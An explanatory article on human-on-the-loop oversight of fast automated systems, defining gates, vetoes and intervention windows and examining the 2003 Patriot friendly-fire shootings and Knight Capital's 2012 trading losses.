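# Human-on-the-loop oversight: review, checkpoints and sign-off for automated systems that act faster than people

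## What it means to be in, on or out of the loop

In human-*on-the-loop* oversight, an automated system acts by default while a person supervises it and can stop, change or redirect its actions. A person is *in the loop* when the system cannot act until that person contributes something, usually an approval. People are *out of the loop* when nobody can affect the action while it still matters. The three terms appear in writing about missile defences, trading software, cars and, more recently, AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a task through many actions of their own, such as running commands on a computer.

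A driver can be in, on and out of the loop in the same car within a minute. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) describes a car that changes lanes only after the driver confirms, so the driver is in the loop for lane changes. The car also chooses its own route around traffic and follows it unless the driver overrules it, so the driver is on the loop for routing. In an emergency, the car brakes too quickly for anyone to correct it, so the driver is out of the loop for that stop.

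So we can't say whether this car "has a human in the loop" until we specify which of its decisions we mean. Much of the confusion about the phrase comes from leaving that out, and some comes from its history, because "loop" has meant two different things.

### From remote arms to weapons

The idea is older than the phrase. In the 1960s Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studied mechanical arms that an operator moves from a distance. A radio signal takes about two and a half seconds to travel to the Moon and back, so an operator on Earth who watches the picture and corrects an arm there always reacts late. The operator can make a small move, wait for the picture to catch up and move again, which is slow. Or the operator can give a computer at the far end a goal and let it make the fine corrections, which engineers call *supervisory control*. Sheridan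 recalls in *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics* that this method offered a way around the delay, and that it helped even when there was no delay, because an arm about to hit or drop something had to react faster than a distant person could.

The loop here was a control loop, in which a machine measures the state of things, compares it with a target, acts, and measures again. In *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, a workshop report for the U.S. National Research Council, Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) reserved the strict sense of "supervisory control" for systems in which a computer closes that loop through its own sensors and effectors (motors, valves and other devices that act on the world). The person sets the starting conditions, adjusts them now and then, and receives information. Their simplest example is a lift attendant who sees a passenger hurrying over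 and presses the "door open" button to reverse doors that would otherwise close.

Sheridan divided the supervisor's job into five functions, which *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) lists as plan, teach, monitor, intervene and learn. On a ship with an autopilot, an officer works out a course (plan), enters it (teach), watches the heading and the other traffic (monitor), takes the wheel when a fishing boat crosses the bow (intervene), and next time sets a course further from the fishing ground (learn). In the 1984 account, these functions feed back into one another at very different speeds. The supervisor makes small adjustments constantly while monitoring, gives new instructions a moderate time after intervening, and applies what they have learned to the next plan only after a long delay.

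Monitoring is the function people perform worst over long periods. Baum and colleagues give the familiar reasons that attention drifts and odd readings come to look normal. They add that the more a machine does alone, the less a person can watch it closely without giving up the benefit of automating it. If they are right, much useful supervision has to happen before the machine starts and after it finishes, and the popular picture of a person at a screen with a hand near the button covers only two of the five functions.

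The words "in" and "on" became prominent through the military. In its 2009 *Air Force UAS Flight Plan*, a long-range plan for unmanned aircraft, the U.S. Air Force predicted that people would increasingly be "on the loop", monitoring the execution of certain decisions. The loop was the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), military shorthand for a fighter's decision cycle. The Air Force expected machines to complete that cycle in micro- or nanoseconds by 2047, and people to still be able to override them instantaneously. Those two expectations are hard to reconcile if the override applies to single decisions, because people can't react that fast. They are more compatible if it applies to the mission as a whole, and under the plan commanders would set the degree of autonomy by type and phase of mission, much as they set rules of engagement for troops.

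Human Rights Watch used the same vocabulary in *Losing Humanity* (2012), which argued for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. It classed robotic weapons as "in the loop" if they need a human command to use force, "on the loop" if they act under an operator who can override them, and "out of the loop" if they act without human input. It also counted a weapon with a human on the loop as fully autonomous if the supervision was so limited that the human was effectively out of the loop.

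According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), the Pentagon's current directive classes a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. This expressly includes weapons that an operator supervises. The Pentagon could therefore class a well-supervised missile defence system as autonomous while its critics considered it less than "fully autonomous", even if both agreed on how it worked. The earlier version of the directive did not require a human in the loop either, and CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that the phrase never appeared in it. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, found that the meaning of "autonomous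 weapons" was still unsettled in July 2026.

### Gates and switches

Baum and Laux propose to drop the spatial picture and ask what the person's contribution does to the output. They give two definitions. Writing H for the person and P for the decision process:

- H is in the loop with respect to P if and only if P cannot effectively produce a decision, by any causal route, without H's contribution.
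- H is on the loop with respect to P if and only if every default course of P effectively produces a decision, and some possible course of P includes an intervention by H that prevents, modifies or overrides that decision, or does the same to P itself.

Both include the qualifier "and if, then because", which means that the condition must be the reason the person holds the position, not just a coincidence. A "decision" can be any output, including a recommendation or a physical action. The default course is what happens if nobody outside the process intervenes.

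When a person is in the loop, no output goes through without them, so they act as a *gate*. A person on the loop is a *switch*, because the system produces output without them but they can change it. The simplest use of a switch is a *veto*, the power to stop an action that would otherwise go ahead.

Engineers had earlier sorted these arrangements along a scale. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of remotely operated underwater vehicles, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) set out ten levels of automation, from a person who does everything to a computer that does everything and ignores the person. Baum and Laux look at the version that Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published in 2000. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto and then goes ahead. If the human has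 fainted, the computer does nothing at level 5 but acts at level 6. The scale doesn't mark this difference and treats the step from 5 to 6 as one more increment, like the step from 4 to 5.

It can be hard to tell whether the operator of a real weapon is in, on or out of the loop. The American C-RAM is a rapid-firing gun that shoots down rockets and mortar rounds aimed at military bases. Human Rights Watch quotes a U.S. Army publication in which a human operator certifies the target, which suggests the operator is in the loop. It also quotes Peter Singer, a writer on robotic warfare, who says the operator really has only a veto, which would mean being on the loop. South Korea's SGR-1, an armed sentry robot installed for testing along the country's northern border, needed a human command to fire, but an engineering journal reported that it also had an automatic mode. If so, whether the soldier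 was in the loop depended on the setting. Germany built a base-defence gun called Mantis whose operator only had to "monitor" automatic detection and firing. Human Rights Watch could not establish whether monitoring included the ability to override. If it did not, the operator could watch but was out of the loop.

The definitions describe a person's position, not how well the person fills it, so a clerk who clicks "approve" without reading is still in the loop. Baum and Laux think a prepared supervisor with a working switch may protect people better than such a clerk. Their argument is relevant to what the law should require of a human overseer.

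Many systems also fit neither definition as a whole. For example, software may pay small insurance claims by itself and pass any claim above a set sum to a person, which is called *escalation*. The first definition doesn't fit because the person isn't needed for every payment. The second doesn't fit because large claims stay unpaid if the person does nothing. The solution is to classify the two kinds of claim separately. The person is in the loop for large claims, and on or out of the loop for small ones, depending on whether anyone can still stop the payment. This is a little awkward, but it usefully raises the question of who sets the sum.

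### During, after and before

Someone on the loop can exert influence at three different times. Baum and Laux call the modes synchronous, asynchronous and anticipatory.

Synchronous oversight happens during the action, as when a person watches a dashboard and can step in at once. It requires that the person can still change the output before it takes effect, and elapsed time matters little. Baum and Laux therefore count a reviewer who goes through a day's decisions before their release as synchronous "with latency". Their example doesn't specify whether the release depends on the review. The reviewer is in the loop if the batch waits for their approval, but only on the loop if it goes out at six o'clock whether or not they have looked.

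Asynchronous work happens after the action. A person reads the logs every evening, or audits a sample each week, and changes the system's settings or has it retrained. This cannot fix the decisions already in the log, but it can reveal a fault that no single decision shows, such as a loan model that turns down one neighbourhood slightly too often.

Anticipatory work happens before the action, through limits, permissions and rules. Nobody can correct a car's emergency stop in progress, but a driver who can adjust how sensitive the braking is, perhaps within a range fixed by law, has shaped every later stop. Other writers call this being "over the loop". Baum and Laux say that anticipatory work acts on a live system, concerns a particular setting in which someone uses it, and stays open to revision in the light of what the system does. This excludes design choices that nobody can revisit, and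 so answers the objection that every designer would be on the loop for ever because all engineering shapes later behaviour.

Only synchronous work can make a person necessary for a particular result. A lift attendant who presses the button, for example, is the reason a particular passenger got in. An auditor or rule-setter changes how likely results are across many cases. Both do *meta-level review*, which means examining the system's goals, rules, limits or overall record instead of its single actions. This scales far better than watching, but it means accepting that some individual errors will get through.

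### In the loop for what?

A mandatory *sign-off*, in which a named person or body must approve a plan, product or release before it takes effect, looks like the firmest kind of human control. It is a gate under the first definition, which includes the word "effectively" to cover such cases. The machine may have finished its calculations long before, but if the result has no force until someone endorses it, that person is in the loop, however routine the endorsement has become. By contrast, if a colleague whose approval isn't required reviews the same result, sees nothing wrong and stays silent, the silence makes no causal difference to that result. The silence still has some value, because the colleague would have objected to a bad result.

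A person who approves a plan is not necessarily in the loop for the actions that follow. Suppose a city engineer must sign the timing plan for 200 sets of traffic lights. Each set completes a cycle every 90 seconds, or 960 a day, so one signature authorizes 192,000 cycles a day. The engineer is in the loop for the plan. For any one cycle, the engineer is at most on the loop if they can override the lights from a control room, and out of the loop if they can't. Similarly, a user who approves an AI agent's plan once is in the loop for the plan, but at most on the loop for each of the thousands of commands the agent then runs.

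Both descriptions of the engineer are true because they refer to different processes. Baum and Laux make the general point that the label depends on how one marks off the process P. This matters when judging a safeguard because a sign-off can catch only what is visible in the thing signed. The engineer can see on paper that a green phase is too short for elderly pedestrians, but not that a sensor will fail in March or that a burst water main will send a whole district's traffic down one street.

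Conversely, a person who approves every command one at a time is in the loop for each of them, but may never have approved their combined effect.

The same care applies to the word *checkpoint*, which means a planned point at which somebody reviews the work. Some checkpoints are gates, where the work waits for the review. At others the work continues during the review, so a project can have many of these without ever waiting for a person.

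### Whether there is time

The definition of being on the loop requires only that a person could intervene successfully in some possible course of events. Even a veto that a person could use only with perfect attention and great luck meets it. The definition needs a condition about time to separate real supervision from the kind Human Rights Watch dismissed.

Call the *intervention window* the time between the first sign a supervisor could act on and the moment the harm can no longer be prevented. Within it the supervisor has to notice the sign, understand it, decide what to do and do it. Supervision of that action can work only if

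time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act < intervention window.

In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, a faulty pump at a waterworks starts adding too much chlorine. The chlorine reading on the screen begins to climb, and 90 seconds later the water leaves a holding tank for people's homes. A supervisor watching one plant notices after 20 seconds, then needs 30 seconds to rule out a broken sensor, 15 to decide and 10 to shut the valve.

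| Situation | Notice | Understand | Decide | Act | Total | Window | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One plant to watch | 20 s | 30 s | 15 s | 10 s | 75 s | 90 s | 15 s to spare |
| Six plants to watch | 60 s | 30 s | 15 s | 10 s | 115 s | 90 s | 25 s late |
| Six plants, with an alarm | 5 s | 30 s | 15 s | 10 s | 60 s | 90 s | 30 s to spare |
| Six plants, alarm, water moving twice as fast | 5 s | 30 s | 15 s | 10 s | 60 s | 45 s | 15 s late |

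The alarm gives the overstretched supervisor enough time to intervene, but not once the plant runs faster. Faster machinery shortens the window for intervening, while the supervisor still needs as long to notice, understand and decide. An alarm only speeds up noticing, so once that takes five seconds, a better alarm gains almost nothing. The remaining options are to lengthen the window (with a bigger tank, for example), to prepare the supervisor to understand and decide faster, or to let a machine close the valve.

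Using single figures for the time needed and the time available also makes the oversight look more effective than it is. Thirty seconds may be a fair estimate for understanding a fault the supervisor has met before. An unfamiliar one might take three minutes, and unfamiliar faults are the main reason for keeping a person there. If the chlorine sensor itself is broken, there may be no sign of a problem until the water has left the tank, which leaves the supervisor no time to intervene.

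In Singer's description of the C-RAM, the operator has half a second to override the gun. A person needs roughly a quarter of a second just to press a button when a light comes on, which leaves about a quarter of a second to understand the situation and decide. Singer adds that few operators are willing to challenge what they take to be the machine's better judgement. Psychologists call this *automation bias*, the tendency to trust an automated system despite evidence that it is wrong, and a shortage of time gives a person little chance to find such evidence. People have since begun to worry about this in choosing targets as well as in shooting down rockets. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports this concern from a hearing in Washington in September.

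Meeting the condition does not guarantee effective oversight. A supervisor with ample time may still look at the wrong screen or lack the authority to shut the valve. But if the condition is not met, the person is out of the loop, at least for that action, whatever the organisation chart shows.

### What happens when the person is late

Even where people can usually respond in time, they will sometimes be late. The system then follows its *default*, which is what it does when the human does nothing. The default is to stop with a gate and to carry on with a veto.

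Air defence has examples of both. Human Rights Watch wrote in 2012 that Israel's Iron Dome detects an incoming rocket, recommends a response in a split second, and needs an operator's command to fire. If the operator hesitates, the system doesn't fire and the rocket lands. The C-RAM's operator has to pay nearly the same attention, but by Singer's account the gun fires at whatever it has selected if the operator hesitates, so a lapse can mean firing at the wrong target.

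In another invented example, a system proposes 10,000 actions, 10 of which are harmful. The supervisor responds in time to nine in ten, harmful or not, and always judges those correctly. With a veto, the supervisor stops nine harmful actions and one goes through, but no good action is delayed. With a gate, no harmful action goes through, because the one the supervisor missed was never approved, but the 999 good actions the supervisor missed are blocked too. The gate is the better choice only if one harmful action does more harm than losing 999 good ones. That could clearly be true of giving a drug that could kill a patient, but it would not be true of spam filtering. This trade-off largely explains why fast, high-volume systems so often end up with vetoes.

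The comparison favors the gate in one respect, because it assumes that the supervisor responds equally quickly under both arrangements, even though they must answer 10,000 times with a gate and only ten times with a veto. But a supervisor with a veto has to find those ten cases among the 10,000 unprompted.

Designers can also change the default with a timer, sometimes unnoticed. If a system treats silence as consent 30 seconds after requesting approval, the person has only a veto, even if the button is still labelled "approve". A train driver's vigilance device has the opposite default. It applies the brakes if the driver doesn't respond at intervals, so the train can't keep moving without the driver. Stopping is a sensible default on rails, where signals protect a halted train. A car that stops dead in the fast lane of a motorway has no such protection, so its designer has to choose another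 response, such as slowing down and pulling over.

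## Patriot missile batteries in 2003: approving or vetoing a shot in seconds

Patriot is a U.S. Army air defence system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a U.S. Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. In both cases a computer had wrongly reported an incoming missile. The best evidence is that a crew approved the first shot and that the second resulted from an officer's order that he or she did not intend as an order to fire.

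### From radar to launch

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a truck-mounted control station where two operators sit at screens. When the radar detects an object, a computer compares its speed and path with stored criteria to classify it, for example as an aircraft or a ballistic missile. The operators see the result as an icon, according to MIT Technology Review. The battery also sends a coded radio query known as IFF ("identification friend or foe"), which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically. The crew's job is to add information the computer lacks, such as where friendly aircraft are flying. Much of this information comes from a battalion command post that links several batteries.

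In semi-automatic mode, the battery fires only after an operator authorizes the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator vetoes the shot. In both modes, an operator can still abort the interceptor in flight.

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s American system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. John Hawley is an Army psychologist who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s. He argues that the logic suited Safeguard but not the lower, busier airspace that Patriot defends, where objects are much easier to misidentify. When the Army first fielded Patriot in the 1980s, its guidance told crews not to use the automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used it against Iraqi Scuds because ballistic missiles left too little time for anything else.

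The launchers can be set separately to standby or ready. On standby they can't fire, whatever mode the battery is in. When the battery is in automatic mode, switching the launchers to ready lets it fire immediately at anything it has classified as a threat.

### The Tornado

Shortly before three in the morning, local time, on 23 March 2003, a Patriot missile hit a Royal Air Force Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait. The aircraft had just begun its descent and was at about 18,000 feet. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, the battery's crew saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmissions, coming straight at them on their screen. The identification friend or foe (IFF) query got no answer, and the crew launched.

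The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad, because programmers had based them on the many types in the world rather than those Iraq was known to have, and a descending Tornado met them. The aircraft's identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment had a fault, probably a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. The battery could have tried a second, unencrypted IFF code that all coalition aircraft used, but nobody had loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach the battalion only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, which refers to the missing links and not to automatic firing.

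The operator probably approved this shot. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, states that the battery needed human approval for each engagement and that the operator gave it. The British summary fits this, since it says the crew launched the missile. Some evidence points the other way. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot's operating protocol in Iraq was "largely automatic", and Hawley writes that batteries remained in automatic mode after this incident, which suggests they were already in it. But Hawley also mentions an automatic mode specifically for ballistic missiles, which may not have covered an anti-radiation missile.

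The sources also disagree about how long the crew had to decide. The Ministry of Defence reports about one minute. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, puts it at less than ten seconds, in a passing remark about how fast crews must decide on ballistic missiles. The two figures may start from different moments, though neither source says so. The British inquiry's figure deserves more weight because the inquiry studied this particular shot and had statements from witnesses on both sides.

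If the crew had done nothing, the Tornado would probably have survived, because the inquiry found that the computer would probably have reclassified it as its path changed. But a crew who believe a missile is about to hit them have a strong reason not to wait, and the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training had not focused on false alarms. U.S. Central Command found no negligence and concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

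### The F/A-18

After the Tornado, commanders apparently wanted a second look before any launch. They left batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby.

On 2 April a Patriot battalion near Karbala, in central Iraq, was on alert for missiles with chemical warheads. Two F/A-18s were flying back from a bombing mission over Baghdad when the battalion's screens showed a ballistic missile. In *Blue On Blue*, Riggs (2004), a television reporter who had earlier travelled with one of the batteries, cites unnamed sources who said the display put the missile's point of impact on that battery's position. The tactical director at the battalion command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." By Hawley's account, the director only wanted to prepare for a shot, and either didn't know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot. The system fired a few seconds later and killed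 one of the pilots, Lieutenant Nathan White.

The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports Central Command's finding that the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. But Hawley, Riggs and CNA (2018), a research organisation that works for the U.S. Navy, all describe a change of launcher status followed by automatic fire. The official summary may have described an order that resulted in a launch as an order to launch. According to Riggs, none of the battalion's data recorders was working, so the exact sequence may never be certain.

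The crews had access to evidence that the object was not a missile. An E-3 radar aircraft had reported both jets as friendly, but Patriot listed them as "unknown" and did not match them with the E-3's report. An operator could also press a tab to see whether the object was moving at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but nobody did so before the launch.

Two batteries and the command post all reported a missile, and according to Central Command each one's report made the others more confident. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, attributes the false track to Patriot radars that were working close together and following the same aircraft. If so, the agreement was much weaker evidence than it seemed, because a single fault could have put the same false track on several screens.

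It is unclear whether the symbol represented the jet. According to CNA, the computer misclassified the F/A-18 itself. Hawley thinks there was nothing where the screen showed a missile, and that the interceptor's seeker, finding no missile, locked onto an aircraft that happened to be nearby. If he is right, a closer look could have shown the crew that the missile was false, but not that they were about to kill a particular pilot.

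After the launch, the tactical director could still veto the shot by aborting the interceptor in flight. An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not doing so. Hawley thought the board was judging in hindsight, and Central Command eventually took no disciplinary action.

Other crews did catch the error. Riggs's sources describe a battery about 100 miles further south, where the second F/A-18 also turned into a missile symbol. The officers there had orders to launch, but they had enough time to examine the flight data and held their fire. The next day the battery near Karbala saw fifteen ballistic missiles on its screen at once. It had lost contact with the command post and had authority to shoot, but its officers no longer trusted the display and did nothing. These accounts come from anonymous sources, so they carry less weight than the inquiries, but they suggest that having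 time to check or a recent reason to doubt the display helped crews hold their fire.

### Whether a gate would have been safer

The Tornado case looks like a failed gate, while the F/A-18 case involved both a gate and a veto. With the launchers on standby, the battalion's batteries could not fire until a person changed the launchers' status, which made that change a gate under Baum and Laux's definition. The commanders had in effect added this approval step after the Tornado was shot down. But the command to change the status sounded like a preparation, and the person who gave it did not realize that it was the approval. After that, the crews could only veto a shot, and they had a few seconds to do so.

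Two shootings also can't show which arrangement fails more often. For that we would need to know how many friendly aircraft the computers misclassified in each mode and how many of those the crews spared.

The difference between a gate and a veto depends on how often the crew fails to answer in time, as an invented example shows. Suppose the computer labels 100 friendly aircraft as missiles. The crew responds in time to 60 of them and, because it has little information apart from the label, recognizes only one in ten of those as a mistake. With a gate, the crew approves 54 wrong shots. With a veto, it stops six and the other 94 go ahead. The gate spares 40 more aircraft, but only because nobody answered in time. If the crew were trained to answer every time but its judgement didn't improve, the gate and the veto would both lead to 90 wrong shots.

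The Army had trained its crews in roughly that way. An approval step protects friendly aircraft when the approver has an independent way to tell that the machine is wrong, or when delay itself helps, as it would have for the Tornado. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had almost no independent information, though it had more time than the battalion near Karbala. That battalion had more information, but nobody looked at it in the few seconds available.

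CNA concludes more broadly from cases like these that having a person decide at the moment of firing does not prevent every mistake. It points out that misidentification by people caused about half of the civilian casualties that U.S. forces inflicted in Afghanistan. Moving decisions earlier helped there, for instance by establishing what normal civilian activity in an area looked like before an operation began.

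Scharre makes the best case for keeping people involved anyway. Crews and commanders could halt the system once it had plainly gone wrong, so two mistakes did not turn into dozens. A fully autonomous Patriot with the same faults might have kept firing at friendly aircraft until it ran out of missiles. This is a good argument for being able to switch the system off between shots, but it doesn't show that anyone could have corrected either shot in the time available.

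### Ironies of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had described the crews' problem twenty years earlier in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper mainly about industrial plants. She argued that designers automate tasks because they consider people slow and unreliable, but then leave people the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate. The operator gets the hardest cases and little practice on the easy ones. Skills fade without use, yet the operator needs more skill than usual when taking over, because something has already gone wrong. She concluded that the most successful automatic systems, in which people rarely need to step in, may require the greatest investment in training.

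Bainbridge also pointed out that if a computer makes a decision because it can weigh more factors faster than a person, the person cannot verify in real time that it has decided correctly. They can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. Patriot crews were in a war zone and expected missiles, so a missile symbol seemed acceptable to them.

The Army did the opposite of what Bainbridge advised. Hawley reports that after 1991 it reduced both the experience of Patriot crews and their training. The Army admitted in a briefing, quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), that twelve years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had weakened some of the skills needed to track all air traffic. Hawley concludes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automated.

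Psychologists call a related difficulty the *out-of-the-loop performance problem*. People who have been supervising an automatic system are slower to detect a failure and take over than people who have been doing the task themselves. Lapses of attention during long monitoring are only one of the causes.

In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested how well people take over when automation fails. Participants made navigation decisions for a car trip, most of them with an expert system, a program that recommends or makes decisions. Some worked unaided, some received advice, some had to approve the program's choice, some could only veto it, and some had no say. Then the program failed and the participants had to decide for themselves. Those who had relied on full automation took longer to decide than those who had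 always worked unaided. They knew the basic facts of the situation about as well, but understood less of what those facts meant. The effect was smaller for participants who had kept some control over the decisions.

Unlike the Patriot crews, the participants were not under fire, and they had lost the program's help outright. The crews had a display that seemed to be working normally, which was arguably worse, since they had no sign that it was time to take over. But the experiment suggests why "watch the screen more carefully" is weak advice, because a person can see everything on the screen and still not have worked out what is going on.

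### What changed, and why the automatic mode stayed

The quickest change was to the firing rules. After Patriot shot down the F/A-18, the Air Force, which controls Patriot's engagements, barred the batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley writes that this in essence took Patriot out of the fight, because ballistic missiles often arrive too soon for anyone to ask permission. By luck, no more ballistic missiles came. Similar restrictions were still in place in 2017.

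The British inquiry led to recommendations for an IFF check with every aircraft after take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. The Defense Science Board urged the Pentagon to repair the encrypted IFF system, which was already known from exercises to perform poorly, and to set up safe corridors for returning aircraft. The U.S. Army (2004) reported changes to Patriot's hardware, software and tactics.

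Training improved less than one might expect. Instructors added scenarios like the two shootings and taught crews to question the computer's classifications, but the Army did not substantially lengthen the courses. Hawley found that mistaken engagements of friendly aircraft were still far too frequent in a 2006 test of software meant to fix many of the faults seen in Iraq. In 2017 he wrote that such errors still occurred in tests, especially when events did not follow the script.

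Nobody proposed abolishing the automatic mode, because a crew that has to approve each interceptor will be overwhelmed if dozens of ballistic missiles arrive together. Hawley accepts this despite his criticism. CNAS (2015), a Washington think tank, counted at least 30 countries with defences that can fire automatically under human supervision, for attacks that come too fast for people to handle. Patriot also performed well against real missiles in 2003. It engaged all nine that threatened its defended areas, and the Defense Science Board judged eight of those engagements successful and the ninth probably successful.

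But the 2003 war was not a mass missile attack, and there were some 41,000 coalition flights compared with those nine missiles. Patriot shot down only about one friendly aircraft per 20,000 flights, but those two aircraft made up 18 percent of U.S. Patriot units' eleven engagements. When almost everything overhead is friendly, even rare misclassifications make up a large share of the alarms. The Board therefore wanted operators to have more control over major actions. An automatic mode can be right for a barrage but wrong on a night when many bombers are returning, so somebody has to choose the mode before the shooting starts and make sure everyone knows which one is on.

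U.S. policy leaves room for that choice. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023, requires that systems allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...", which need not mean approving each shot. It also calls for realistic testing, trained operators, and controls that clearly show a system's status, which could have helped the tactical director near Karbala. New autonomous weapons generally need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding, but the directive exempts certain supervised defences against sudden or massed attacks.

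Some campaigners want a fixed minimum time as well. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) recommends that Congress guarantee a person at least five seconds before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force, with waivers for commanders and an exclusion for time-critical defensive systems. The exclusion could cover Patriot in its missile defence role. Even without the exclusion, a five-second minimum would have done little to protect the Tornado, because the Patriot crew already had about a minute, by the British account, but was looking at the wrong symbol.

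## Knight Capital in 2012: limits and automatic halts set before trading

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed U.S. shares. On 1 August 2012 its software sent out millions of unintended orders, and the firm lost more than $460 million. Its staff had about 45 minutes to stop the orders, far longer than the Patriot crews had, but they tried to find the fault while the orders kept going out. The main source is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) order setting out its findings. Knight settled without admitting or denying them.

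### The server that kept the old code

Knight's order router, SMARS, received customers' "parent" orders and split them into smaller "child" orders, which it sent to exchanges. It still contained a function called Power Peg that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had relied on a counter to stop sending child orders once the parent order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the router and did not test Power Peg again. After that, if an order had activated Power Peg, it would have kept sending child orders even after the parent order was filled.

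In July 2012 Knight updated the router for a new retail trading program at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting on an order, that had once switched on Power Peg. Knight meant to delete Power Peg in the same update. It installed the update on its eight servers in stages from 27 July, but a technician missed one server. Knight did not require a second technician to check the work, and nobody noticed. Installing software in stages gives people several chances to catch a mistake if somebody checks the work between stages.

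The first sign of trouble came at 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, when an internal system began e-mailing staff about an error in SMARS, described as "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these e-mails before the market opened at 9:30.

Once trading began, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth, which lacked the new code, ran Power Peg, which kept sending child orders for parent orders that had already been filled. Knight's technology team looked for the problem while the router stayed connected to the market. The team then removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Undoing the latest change is a common response to a software failure, but in this case it caused Power Peg to run on those seven servers as well.

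In about 45 minutes the router turned 212 customer orders into four million trades. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks and had sold $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others that it did not own. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading while the price moved by more than ten percent, so other investors also got distorted prices. The Associated Press' *Knight Capital will pay $12M for trading glitch* (2013) reports that Knight's own shares lost three-quarters of their value in two days. Getco, a rival that helped rescue the firm, later merged with it.

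### What a faster stop would have saved

A loss of $460 million over 45 minutes is about $10.2 million a minute. If the losses had built up evenly, an earlier stop would have had these effects:

| Orders stop after | Loss | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| 45 minutes (as happened) | $460 million | none |
| 10 minutes | $102 million | $358 million |
| 1 minute | $10 million | $450 million |

This is a simplification. Knight's loss depended on the prices at which it could close its positions, and large positions are harder to close without moving the price. The team's attempted repair also made the problem worse partway through. Both suggest that the first minutes cost less than the average, so a quick stop would probably have saved more than the table shows.

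### Why the people watching could not stop it

The e-mails named the router and the faulty function, and the first arrived 89 minutes before the market opened. But Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read such messages when they came in. Nobody acted on them before the opening or used them to diagnose the problem afterwards.

At the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up in the "33 Account", which temporarily held trades that Knight's systems could not match to a customer's order. PMON, the firm's main tool for monitoring risk, displayed positions but not their limits, so viewers had to know the limits already. It sent no automatic alerts, and its reports became late and inaccurate when trading was heavy. The 33 Account also held trades from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the new ones came from.

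On the timing condition, the staff noticed the fault quickly but took too long to understand it. They could have stopped it sooner by disconnecting the router first and looking for the cause later. Knight had no procedure for serious incidents, and the SEC found that its technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. The router, SMARS, carried about one percent of U.S. share trading, so engineers without instructions would understandably rather repair it than disconnect it.

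The 33 Account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to any control that could block orders. Knight also had no firm-wide limit that could block them. If the unwanted positions grew evenly, they passed $2 million in less than a second, and they ended at more than 3,000 times that amount.

Knight's slower reviews had missed these weaknesses. Its compliance staff listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but did not consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. In October 2011 one of Knight's trading desks mistakenly used test data in live trading, which cost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that problem without asking whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. In March 2012 the chief executive signed the annual certification of the firm's risk controls without noticing that, because of a drafting error, it stated only that Knight had "processes"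 to comply with the rules.

### Limits that a machine enforces

The SEC already had a rule meant to prevent this kind of loss. The Market Access Rule, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011) in the Code of Federal Regulations, applies to brokers with direct access to an exchange. They must have controls reasonably designed to reject:

- orders that would take the firm or a customer past a credit or capital threshold set in advance;
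- orders outside suitable limits on price or size, whether singly or over a short period;
- orders that appear to be duplicates.

The broker must keep these financial limits under its own direct control and review them at least once a year.

Under such a rule, people set the limit beforehand, and a machine halts trading when trading reaches it. This is anticipatory oversight in Baum and Laux's sense. The rule also changes the default at the limit from continuing to stopping, so the firm doesn't depend on someone watching the right screen.

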